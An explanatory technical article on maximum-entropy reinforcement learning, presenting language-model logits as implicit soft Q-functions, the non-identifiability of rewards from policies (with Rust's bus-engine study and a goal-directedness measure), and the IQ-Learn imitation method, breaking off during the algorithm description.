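# Softmax policies and next-token predictors as implicit soft Q-functions

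## Rewards, soft values and softmax policies

Given a piece of text, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Agents that learn by trial and error often use a softmax to choose their actions.

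If an agent earns reward and also a bonus for acting randomly, its best policy is a softmax over the values of its actions. An action's value is the reward it brings now plus the best total of reward and bonus that can follow. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, interpreted a language model's logits as values of this kind, with the model as the best response to some reward. Every next-token prediction would then contain an estimate of how the rest of the text will go, although logits seem to concern only the next token, and somebody could extract the reward. But the interpretation may only relabel the model's existing probabilities.

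### Rewards and ordinary values

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes the underlying decision problem. At each step, an agent in a state s takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r(s,a). The world then moves to a new state s′, perhaps partly by chance. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. In the study of taxi drivers in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), the state is a segment of road, the action is a move at an intersection, and the reward is the negative of a cost that combines time, fuel, safety and stress.

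In the standard problem, the agent tries to maximize its expected total reward. The ordinary Q-function, Q(s,a), is the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts optimally. By the Bellman equation, Q(s,a) equals r(s,a) plus the expected value of the largest Q in the next state. If there is no final step, a discount factor γ below one shrinks later rewards so that the total stays finite.

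An agent that maximises only reward takes the action with the highest Q. As Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, a deterministic policy is optimal for this objective as long as the agent can see the full state. A policy that picks one action 60% of the time and another 40% is suboptimal unless both actions have the highest Q. Making a softmax policy optimal therefore requires a different objective.

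### The bonus for randomness

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for the entropy of the policy, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), with the sum over actions. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log n, when n actions are equally likely. The agent now maximises the expected sum, over all steps, of

r(s,a) + α H(π(·|s)),

with each step discounted as before. The temperature α sets the price of randomness in units of reward.

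Take first a single choice among a few actions with known rewards r(a). A policy p scores

J(p) = Σ p(a) r(a) − α Σ p(a) log p(a).

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, find the best p by comparing it with a well-chosen candidate. Define a number V and a policy π by

V = α log Σ exp(r(a)/α) and π(a) = exp((r(a) − V)/α).

V is simply the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The second formula rearranges to r(a) = V + α log π(a), and substituting this into J(p) gives

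J(p) = V − α Σ p(a) log(p(a)/π(a)).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from π, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are equal. Therefore no policy can score above V, and only the softmax policy π scores exactly V.

For several choices in a row, Levine repeats the argument backwards from the end. At the last step nothing follows, so the result above applies unchanged, and arriving in a state s is worth V(s). One step earlier, an action brings its own reward plus the expected V of the state it leads to, and this sum takes the place of r(a). Carried back to the beginning, the argument yields three formulas:

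Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

The first two make up the soft Bellman equation, where Q is the soft Q-function and V is the soft value. It differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in replacing the maximum with a log-sum-exp. The log-sum-exp is never smaller than the maximum and exceeds it by at most α log n, the largest possible bonus for one choice among n actions. When the process never ends and γ is below one, repeating the soft backup still converges to a single fixed point, because each backup multiplies any error by at most γ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this result for any fixed policy and bounded reward, and Haarnoja and colleagues give it for the optimal policy.

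Taking logarithms in the third formula gives the identity on which everything else turns:

α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The right-hand side is the soft advantage, which is the action's value minus the state's value. With discrete actions it is never positive, because log-probabilities are never positive. Even the best action has a value below V, which also includes a bonus for the policy's entropy.

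A softmax over ordinary Q-values gives a different policy. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first stretch. A driver who applies a softmax to ordinary values at each junction splits evenly between the two first moves, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy driver takes each route a third of the time, because the soft value of the shared stretch includes a bonus for the fork ahead. On withheld trips from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the maximum-entropy model gave the routes actually driven an average log-probability of −6.85, against −7.91 for the junction-by-junction model. The models differed much less in predicting the single most likely route, with the maximum-entropy model's predictions sharing 78.8% of the distance with the real route, against 77.3% for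 the other model.

### Where the formalism came from

People have derived these equations for several reasons. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, list probabilistic inference, easier computation in control problems, smoothing of the maximum, robustness to noise and exploration among them, and all lead to the same softmax. The papers on language models mostly trace the idea to Ziebart. The taxi paper treated randomness in the environment only approximately, assuming it has little effect on behaviour. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed that restriction by conditioning each action only on what the agent has seen so far, and derived the soft recursion for Q and V. The usual citation is Ziebart's thesis of the same year, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of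 Maximum Causal Entropy*.

The repair matters when an action can have more than one outcome. Levine shows that a more naive derivation replaces the expected V of the next state with a soft maximum over outcomes, as though the agent could influence which one occurs. The resulting policy takes large risks for a small chance of a high reward. This problem does not arise in text generation, because adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome.

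In 2017 Haarnoja and colleagues turned the recursion into soft Q-learning, an algorithm for deep networks and continuous actions, and tested it on simulated swimming and walking robots. The same year Schulman and colleagues connected soft Q-learning with policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly towards higher reward. Soft Q-learning instead adjusts a Q-function to reduce a squared prediction error. When that Q-function is written as V plus a multiple of the policy's log-probability, the gradient of the error splits into a policy gradient and a term that corrects V, provided the agent draws its actions from its own current softmax. Training a policy and training a soft Q-function can therefore be the same procedure under the entropy bonus. This is good support for reading the logits of an agent trained in that way as values, but weaker support for reading a pretrained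 language model's logits as values, because the model learned from text without any reward.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

Adding 5 to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, because each exponential grows by the same factor and that factor cancels in the division. In the identity above, Q and V both rise by 5, so their difference stays the same. A policy therefore determines the soft Q-function only up to one constant per state, and the constants in different states are independent. Schulman and colleagues accordingly describe policy-gradient methods as finding the optimal Q-function "up to an additive constant".

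The next-token loss depends only on the probabilities, which do not change when the same constant is added to all the logits at a position. V can be computed from a network's raw logits, but its value is then a by-product of architecture and initialisation. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) trains this free parameter as a separate energy function, a score for how plausible a text is, which requires an additional training objective. Rafailov and colleagues also acknowledge the free parameter, and add that because of it the values may not change smoothly along a text.

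Losing the constant is a problem because V is the part that compares states. Differences between logits show which token is better at a given point in the text, but not whether the text so far is going well. Judging that would require V at two different points on a common scale.

Temperature has a similar ambiguity, because the policy depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature. Doubling both α and every reward leaves behaviour unchanged, so the units of any reward inferred from a policy are a convention. With rewards held fixed, α controls how strongly the policy favours the better action. If two actions differ in soft Q by 1, the better one gets 73% of the probability at α = 1 and 52% at α = 10, while at α = 0.1 the worse one is chosen about once in 22,000 times. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) notes that α = 0 recovers ordinary reward maximisation and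 that the optimal policy is stochastic for any α above zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions that the agent still does not seek randomness for its own sake, since a large enough difference in Q outweighs the entropy bonus.

### Text as a series of choices

For language, the state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token attached. Rafailov and colleagues call this the token-level decision process. It ends with an end-of-text token and normally has no discount. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) had earlier described next-symbol models as policies whose states are the beginnings of sequences. One can also treat a whole response as a single action, which makes the one-choice derivation sufficient but hides how value spreads over the tokens.

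Certain transitions bring a simplification. Multiply the token probabilities along a response, or equivalently add up the differences Q − V. Each Q contains the V of the next state, which the following difference subtracts again, so that all the intermediate values cancel and

α log π(response) = total reward − V(prompt).

The probability of a response thus depends only on its total reward, not on how that reward is spread over the tokens. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) use this relation to match every next-token model with a model that scores whole sequences. They identify the match as a special case of the soft Bellman equation.

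Training a chatbot usually starts from a model that already writes well, and developers want to change it without wrecking it. They therefore penalise it for departing from a reference model π_ref, generally a copy of the starting point. The penalty for a token is β log(π/π_ref), whose average over tokens is β times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference. Written out, reward minus penalty is

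r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) − β log π(a|s).

The average of the last term is β times the policy's entropy, so this is a maximum-entropy problem with temperature β and a modified reward, r + β log π_ref. The modified reward is lower for tokens that are unlikely under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, a reference probability of one in a thousand reduces a token's reward by 0.69. Rafailov and colleagues described in 2024 a practice in which a reward model trained on human comparisons scored only the finished response, so the modified reward for every token before the last was just β log π_ref.

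Papers differ in how they treat the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues include it in the reward, so β log π equals Q − V and the logits serve as Q. Schulman and colleagues keep it separate, with π = π_ref exp((Q − V)/β), so Q − V equals β log(π/π_ref) and a token's value depends on how its probability compares with its probability under the reference. The policy is the same in both cases, but the Q-value of a given token differs by β log π_ref. With a uniform reference, this difference is the same for every token and the KL penalty reduces to the plain entropy bonus, up to a constant.

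### A model with two tokens

For example, a language model might have a vocabulary of just *a* and *b* and always produce two-token responses. The first token is *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4. After *a*, the second token is *a* or *b* with probability 0.5 each. After *b*, it is *a* with probability 0.9 and *b* with probability 0.1. The responses *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* then have probabilities 0.30, 0.30, 0.36 and 0.04.

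Suppose α = 1, there is no discount, and all reward arrives at the second token. The reward equals the logarithm of the response's probability, which is −1.20 for *aa* and *ab*, −1.02 for *ba*, and −3.22 for *bb*. Working backwards, the soft value is log(0.30 + 0.30) = −0.51 after *a* and log(0.36 + 0.04) = −0.92 after *b*. There is no reward for the first token, so these are also the soft Q-values of choosing *a* or *b* first.

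| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Soft Q | Soft value of the text so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | *a* | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0 |
| (empty) | *b* | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0 |
| *a* | *a* | 0.5 | −1.20 | −0.51 |
| *a* | *b* | 0.5 | −1.20 | −0.51 |
| *b* | *a* | 0.9 | −1.02 | −0.92 |
| *b* | *b* | 0.1 | −3.22 | −0.92 |

In each row, Q minus V is the log-probability, up to rounding. An agent that maximized only reward would open with *b*, because *ba* is the best single response. The soft agent opens with *a* more often. Its expected reward is almost the same either way (−1.20 after *a*, −1.24 after *b*), but the second choice adds an entropy bonus of 0.69 after *a* and only 0.33 after *b*. A softmax over ordinary Q-values leaves out this bonus and would open with *a* only 45% of the time.

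If we halve the temperature and keep the rewards the same, each response's probability becomes proportional to the square of its old value. The probability of *ba* rises to 0.42, and the chance of opening with *a* falls from 0.60 to 0.58. Users of language models often lower the "temperature" in another way, by dividing the logits at each step by a number below 1. For this model, dividing by 0.5 instead raises the chance of opening with *a* from 0.60 to 0.69, because this method sharpens each choice separately without recalculating the soft values of what follows.

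The model can also serve as a reference. If *bb* has a reward of 2.30 (the logarithm of 10), the other responses have a reward of zero, and β = 1, then the weight of *bb* grows tenfold. After renormalising, the four responses have probabilities 0.22, 0.22, 0.26 and 0.29. The chance of opening with *b* rises from 0.40 to 0.56, although the reward comes only at the second token, because the soft value carries information about the outcome back to the earlier choice.

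By contrast, every Q and V in the table came from the model's own probabilities. Adding 0.51 to both Q-values after *a* and 0.92 to both after *b* gives numbers that describe the same model equally well but correspond to a different reward, in which each token's reward is its own log-probability. Some such reward exists for any policy that gives every token a nonzero probability, and one can compute it by running the soft Bellman equation in reverse, as *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) does to learn from demonstrations. The existence of a reward is therefore weak evidence of anything. Calling logits "values" adds information only if the values settle something the probabilities leave open, such as the constant in each state, or predict a fact that wasn't used to compute them, such as which of two answers a person will prefer.

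## Why every full-support policy is optimal for some reward

Take any policy π with full support, meaning that every action has a probability above zero in every state, and let the reward be

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s).

Suppose the soft value V is zero everywhere. Then Q = r = α log π, so V(s) = α log Σ π(a|s) = α log 1 = 0, which matches the assumption. The soft-optimal policy is therefore exp((Q − V)/α) = π.

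That completes the proof, because the soft Bellman equation has only one solution when the process ends after a fixed number of steps or γ is below one. An agent that follows π receives negative rewards, and on average the entropy bonus exactly cancels them.

The argument holds for any full-support π, however it was produced. An untrained network is optimal for some reward, and so is a loaded die with one face per word. Rafailov and colleagues' remark that any language model is optimal for some reward is true for the same reason, which so far involves nothing specific to language models.

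### The full set of compatible rewards

Setting V to zero was only a convenience. Pick any function V of the state, and let

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

Adding γ E[V(s′)] to the reward gives the soft Q-function, Q(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s). Its log-sum-exp over actions at temperature α is V(s), and its softmax is π. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that for a fixed environment, temperature and discount factor, this family contains every reward compatible with π, with exactly one reward for each choice of V.

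Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The remaining n numbers are the per-state constants.

Any two rewards in the family differ by V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] for some function V. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) had already derived this expression for reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to speed up learning. These additions can backfire. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for each step towards a goal, with no penalty for stepping away, can keep collecting bonuses by walking back and forth. Ng and colleagues showed that adding a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for any "potential" function Φ, never changes which policy is optimal. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other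 change can alter the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. Setting Φ = −V and averaging over s′ gives the difference above.

The entropy bonus narrows the ambiguity. For an agent that maximises reward alone, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, and Cao and colleagues note that if the agent always takes the same action in a state, any positive reward for that action and zero for the rest will fit. A softmax policy also takes inferior actions, and we can infer how much worse they are from how often it takes them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result on shaping to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies. Choosing a single reward function requires a convention, and *Statistical Analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares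 criterion.

### Three rewards for one model

The table gives three rewards from the family for the earlier language model that writes two tokens, each *a* or *b*, with α = 1 and no discounting. One gives each token its own log-probability as reward, so V is zero everywhere. Another gives reward only at the end. The last comes from setting V to 5 after an opening *a* and to zero elsewhere.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Paid at each token | Paid at the end | V = 5 after *a* |
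|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | *a* | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0 | −5.51 |
| (empty) | *b* | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0 | −0.92 |
| *a* | *a* | 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.20 | 4.31 |
| *a* | *b* | 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.20 | 4.31 |
| *b* | *a* | 0.9 | −0.11 | −1.02 | −0.11 |
| *b* | *b* | 0.1 | −2.30 | −3.22 | −2.30 |

All three produce the same policy, so the reward of a single token means very little by itself. In the last column, the reward for *a* alone would suggest that the agent rarely opens with *a*, but it does so 60% of the time.

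The totals are another matter. Up to rounding, every column gives −1.20 for *aa* and *ab*, −1.02 for *ba* and −3.22 for *bb*. As before, the intermediate values cancel along a response, which leaves

total reward = α log π(response) + V(prompt) − V(end).

If finished texts have no further value, the last term is zero, and each text's total reward is fixed up to one constant per prompt. Compatible rewards can differ only in that constant and in how they divide the total among the tokens. Under all of them, *aa* has a higher total reward than *bb* by log(0.30/0.04) = 2.01.

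Total rewards still can't be compared between prompts, because of the prompt constant. A model may give its most likely answer to one question a probability of 0.9 and its most likely answer to another 0.01, yet either answer could have the higher total reward. The assumption about finished texts also matters. Cao and colleagues allow final states to have a known reward, but an unknown one could account for any difference between responses. With a discount below one, the sum left after the cancellation gives later tokens less weight, so it no longer equals the log-probability of the response.

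So the reading does determine something, but anyone who can compute a response's log-probability already has it.

### Zero probabilities and unknown temperatures

The proof needs full support because it uses the logarithm of each token's probability, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. No finite reward makes a soft-optimal agent avoid a token completely. Programs that generate text often violate this condition by keeping only the most likely tokens and giving the rest zero probability, which is called truncation. The theorem still holds if the discarded tokens are treated as unavailable, but then the list of available tokens in each state becomes part of the explanation, and that list already describes much of the behaviour. The underlying network still has full support, so truncation is mainly a problem for an observer who sees only the generated text.

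An observer who doesn't know α can still rank the responses to a prompt, but cannot tell whether the 2.01 gap between *aa* and *bb* outweighs some outside reward. If the temperature varied from state to state, even the ranking could change, because each token's log-probability would be scaled by a different temperature.

### Agents that plan badly

So far we have assumed that the agent is soft-optimal. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward and a planner, where a planner is any function from rewards to policies. Any reward then fits any policy, because there is always a planner that outputs the observed policy for every reward.

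Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, for instance the one with the shortest computer program, helps little. Every explanation has to reproduce the policy, and some degenerate explanations contain almost nothing else. One combines the constant planner with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for the observed action and 0 for the others. Flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the program, so the explanation that a person competently pursues a goal is about as simple as the explanation that they want the opposite and consistently act against that desire.

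Watching the person in more environments may not help, because the planner may be defective in all of them. The simplicity argument depends on the programming language. A contrived language could express the intended explanation in a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann claim the result only for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. They conclude that we need assumptions about how people plan that cannot come from observation alone. Soft optimality is one such assumption.

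In the opening proof, r = α log π and V is zero, so the future makes no difference to any choice, and an agent that considers only immediate reward acts exactly like one that plans to the end of the text. Cao and colleagues similarly point out that methods assuming action probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the reward tacitly treat the demonstrator as myopic. The existence of a compatible reward therefore doesn't show whether a next-token predictor takes later text into account.

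### Harold Zurcher's buses

Economists met this problem in the 1980s. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) set out to infer the costs faced by Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher either kept a bus's engine or had it replaced, and Rust used ten years of these decisions on 104 buses.

Zurcher knew things that the records did not contain, such as a driver's report on how a bus was running or whether the workshop had a free bay. Rust treated these as random costs with an extreme-value distribution, a standard choice because it gives simple formulas. The probability of each action is then a softmax over values, and the value of a state is a log-sum-exp. These are the soft Bellman equations with α = 1, apart from a constant, but the model does not reward randomness. Zurcher always takes the best action given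 what he knows, and his choices look random only to the economist, so a softmax policy is no evidence that an agent values randomness.

As usual, Rust could not infer the absolute level or the scale of operating costs from behaviour. He set the costs to zero for a new engine and used actual replacement bills, which averaged $9,499 for the newer buses, to convert the estimates into dollars.

Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead. When Rust assumed that operating costs rise linearly with mileage, a discount factor of 0.9999 fitted the decisions significantly better than a discount factor of zero, which would make Zurcher myopic. A later replication, *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, resolved discrepancies in how the data had been processed and found essentially the same p-values. But when Rust allowed costs to be any function of mileage, the two discount factors fitted equally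 well, with a log-likelihood of −261.641 for both, so the evidence for foresight depended on the assumed shape of the cost curve.

Rust still had good reasons to reject the myopic model, but they came partly from outside the replacement records. The myopic model fit the pooled data only if operating costs rose about 27 times as fast with mileage as in the forward-looking model, and Rust considered this implausible. When he asked Zurcher which curve best described Zurcher's own replacement rates, Zurcher chose curves that flatten out at 7 or 8% a month after 350,000 miles, as the forward-looking model with gradually rising costs predicts.

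The choice between the myopic and forward-looking models affects forecasts. For the 1975 buses, both predicted the same number of replacements at the actual parts price of $4,343, but the myopic model predicted more at lower prices and fewer at higher ones. Engine prices had hardly changed over the period, so the data contained almost no direct evidence about which model's forecasts were right at other prices.

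### Which predictions survive

An economist may not need the true reward if every compatible reward gives the same forecast. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, work out when this happens, taking the discount factor and the distribution of the hidden costs as known. (Rust's two demand curves came from different discount factors, so they fall outside this analysis.)

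Forecasts remain valid if a policy change adds predetermined amounts to the payoffs, or if it removes an option and the remaining options still lead to the same states. They generally fail if the change multiplies some payoffs by a percentage or alters how actions lead to new states.

In one of their examples, a firm decides each period whether to be active in a market. The true cost of entry is 9, a departing firm receives a scrap value of 10, and staying active has a fixed cost of 5.5. An economist who sees only the firm's choices and operating profits needs a further assumption, and in practice would set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. Either assumption reproduces the observed behaviour exactly, including a 73.0% chance of entry when demand is low. The table compares their predictions for two subsidies that are equivalent under the true costs.

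| Costs used | Entry cost | Chance of entry after a subsidy of 0.9 | Chance of entry after a 10% cut in entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 9 | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Scrap value set to zero | −0.5 | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cost set to zero | 113.5 | 80.3% | 99.8% |

If the scrap value is set to zero, the firm appears to receive a payment for entering. The 10% cut in the entry cost shrinks this payment, so the model wrongly predicts less entry. If the fixed cost is set to zero, the estimated entry cost is so large that the 10% cut amounts to a huge subsidy.

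Data that bear directly on V can help distinguish between rewards that fit the same policy. In a study of US farmland, Kalouptsidi and colleagues used resale prices to measure what a field is worth to its owner, which is the value of a state. The prices were inconsistent with an earlier assumption that leaving land out of crops has no switching cost. Replacing that assumption with the price data did not change the forecast of how land use responds to crop returns in the long run, but it changed the forecast response to a fertiliser tax and in some cases reversed its direction.

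In text too, adding a known bonus to certain responses multiplies their probabilities by exp(bonus/α) before renormalising, whichever compatible reward one starts from. But the effect of doubling only the first token's reward depends on the starting reward. In the two-token model, the chance of opening with *a* rises from 60% to 69% if the reward was given at each token, stays at 60% if it was given at the end, and falls to 1.5% if V = 5 after *a*.

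Suppose the model may no longer write *b* after *b*, which rules out the response *bb*. Under all three rewards, a soft-optimal agent keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining three responses. It therefore opens with *b* 37.5% of the time instead of 40%, since that opening now has less value. A program that merely blocks the token during generation leaves the first choice at 40%. How often a model opens with *b* after the ban is thus a test of foresight, at least if the model has had a chance to adapt, for example through further training.

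### Giving the claim content

The claim that a policy maximises a reward is informative if some possible behaviour would contradict it. One way to make the claim testable is to observe the same reward in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues consider two agents that have the same reward but differ in their discount factors or in the consequences of their actions. Each agent's policy gives a version of the family formula, and subtracting one from the other removes the reward and leaves linear equations for the two value functions. If the environments differ enough, at most one reward fits both agents, up to a constant. If none fits, the agents do not share a reward. Text generation offers few natural experiments like this, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text.

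Restricting the reward can also help identify it. Suppose the reward for an action in a state is the same at every time step, the process has a fixed length and the final values are known. Cao and colleagues show that the policy can then determine the reward up to a constant, for instance when actions have deterministic outcomes, the agent can stay in its starting state, and it can reach every other state from there in time. This does not work for text. Every token makes the text longer, so no state recurs, and a different constant can be added to the rewards in each state without affecting behaviour. A useful restriction on rewards for text needs another basis, such as a hypothesis about which features of the text matter.

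MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn such hypotheses into a measure. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict what it does. For a proposed utility function U, they consider the soft-optimal policies for U at every temperature and find the one that best predicts the observed policy π. The score is its advantage over guessing uniformly among the n available actions:

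MEG(π) = max over p of E[Σ (log p(a|s) − log(1/n))],

where MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, p ranges over those soft-optimal policies, and the expectation is over the behaviour of π.

The first example is a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting soft-optimal policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average log-probability of its predictions is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69. Because the measure searches over temperatures, multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't change the score, so the utility's units don't need to be known. A system scores zero for any outcome it cannot influence.

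The search includes negative temperatures, so a mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19. This is a mild form of the sign problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when a policy does worse than chance.

Restricting what U may depend on keeps the measure from being trivial. If U can be any function of the actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs "would not be very insightful". In the two-token model, if each response's utility is its log-probability, the best prediction is the model itself, and the score is log 4 minus the entropy of the responses, or 0.17. Any model with the same entropy would get 0.17, whatever it tended to write. A narrower hypothesis is that the model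 aims to produce two different letters, which it does 66% of the time. This hypothesis scores only 0.05, but its score depends on what the model tends to write, and a different model could have scored zero.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it off course. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero for both the true reward and the best utility function a small neural network could find. They then enlarged the goal area from one square to four and scored optimal agents. The score for the true reward fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting utility stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its path well. A high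 score can therefore point to a narrower goal than the one the agent was optimising.

The measure also depends on which situations we observe the agent in. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start leads them into different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions could help, because a genuine goal should still predict behaviour after conditions change, while a spurious one may fit only the original setting. They leave this to future work.

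## Inverse soft Q-learning: imitation through a single value function

A compatible reward is easy to compute when the whole policy is known. An imitation learner has only a few recordings of an expert, which cover a small part of the situations the learner will meet. Behavioural cloning treats imitation as prediction and raises the probability of the expert's action in each recorded state. It gives no guidance in states missing from the recordings, and the learner's small mistakes tend to lead it into such states.

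Garg and colleagues built a small environment to show this. The first move leads by chance to one of two states, and the expert never enters the second in the only recorded demonstration. A cloned policy therefore did not learn the move that leads out of the second state, and it averaged 54 points out of 100. Their method, IQ-Learn, scored 100 because it could try moves in the environment, without seeing any rewards, and learn which one leads back to where the expert went.

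IQ-Learn is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so it infers a reward and a policy that optimizes it. Earlier methods used separate models for the reward and the policy, while IQ-Learn trains one Q-function and computes both from it.

### A game between a reward and a policy

Inverse reinforcement learning has a standard formulation as a game. One player picks a reward r that makes the expert score better than the learner, and the other picks the learner's policy π in response:

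max over r, min over π of E_E[r(s,a)] − E_π[r(s,a)] − H(π) − ψ(r).

E_E is an average over the states and actions the expert visits, and E_π is the same average for the learner, with later visits discounted in both. H(π) is the learner's entropy at the states it visits, and the temperature is 1. For a fixed reward, the policy player faces the maximum-entropy problem from the first section. The regulariser ψ penalises extreme rewards, because without it the reward player could double any gap between expert and learner by doubling the reward.

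Solving the game directly requires running a full round of reinforcement learning after every change to the reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) instead trains a policy network against a second network that tries to distinguish the learner's behavior from the expert's. Garg and colleagues considered such training unstable and sensitive to small implementation details.

### Exchanging rewards for Q-functions

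For any Q and π, let V^π(s) be the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) over the policy's actions. The inverse soft Bellman operator turns Q into a reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V^π(s′)].

If the policy is fixed and γ is below one, each reward corresponds to exactly one Q. For all state–action pairs at once, the equation is r = Q − γP(Q − log π), where the matrix P averages over the next state and the next action. This linear system in Q has a unique solution because I − γP is invertible. Many rewards still fit the same behaviour, but each has its own Q-function, so the reward player can choose a Q instead of a reward without excluding any reward.

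The exchange simplifies the learner's side of the game. Its reward plus entropy becomes the average of V^π(s) − γV^π(s′) over its own visits. Each subtracted value cancels against the next step's V^π(s), which leaves only (1 − γ) times the average value of the starting state. The objective is now

E_E[Q(s,a) − γV^π(s′)] − (1 − γ) E[V^π(s₀)] − ψ.

Ignoring the regulariser, π enters only through V^π, always with a minus sign, so the policy player's best move is to make V^π as high as possible in every state. As shown in the first section, the softmax of Q does this and makes V^π the log-sum-exp of Q. Since this gives the best policy for any Q directly, the game reduces to a maximisation over Q alone.

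This remaining problem is concave in Q because the log-sum-exp is a convex function of Q and appears with a minus sign. Any local maximum is therefore a global maximum. This guarantee applies when Q is a table of numbers. When a neural network computes Q, the objective is generally not concave in the network's weights.

### The penalty on large rewards

Most of the experiments use ψ(r) = c E_E[r²], a penalty on the squared reward at the expert's states and actions. (Garg and colleagues write the weight c as 1/4α, but α is the temperature here.) Let ρ_E and ρ_π be how often the expert and the learner visit a given state–action pair. The reward for that pair contributes (ρ_E − ρ_π)r − cρ_E r² to the objective, which is largest at

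r = (1 − ρ_π/ρ_E) / 2c.

The best reward is positive for moves that the expert makes more often than the learner and negative for moves that the expert makes less often. Substituting this reward back into the objective gives the χ² divergence between the two sets of visits, divided by 4c. To compute this divergence, we square the difference in frequency for each pair, divide by the expert's frequency, and sum over all pairs.

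Under this formula, if the learner matched the expert perfectly, the reward would be zero everywhere, and the best response to a zero reward is to act at random. So unless the expert also acts at random, the solution is a policy slightly different from the expert's, and the reward comes from that difference.

The squared penalty also weakens the guarantees above, which require an objective that never falls as the implied reward rises. However, r − cr² rises only up to r = 1/(2c). The optimal reward never exceeds that value, so the solution is still unique, but the objective is less well behaved away from the solution.

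### The loss and the algorithm

When the learner cannot practise, it has no visits of its own and the recordings may contain few starting states. Garg and colleagues use the fact that the cancellation works for any policy's visits, including the expert's. They replace (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] with the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over the recorded steps. The γV(s′) terms then cancel outside the penalty, and the loss to minimise is

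L(Q) = −E_E[Q(s,a) − V(s)] + c E_E[(Q(s,a) − γV(s′))²],

where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a).

Since Q − V is the log-probability of the expert's action, the first term is the behavioural-cloning loss. The per-state constants affect only the second term, the squared reward implied by Q, because it compares Q in one state with V in the next. This penalty determines the constants and is the only part of the objective that uses information about how states follow one another. When c = 0, the objective reduces to behavioural cloning.

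Training with a finite set of actions repeats a short loop:

1. Draw a batch of recorded steps (s, a, s′).
2. Compute Q for every action in s and s′, and take the log-sum-exp to get V.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss.

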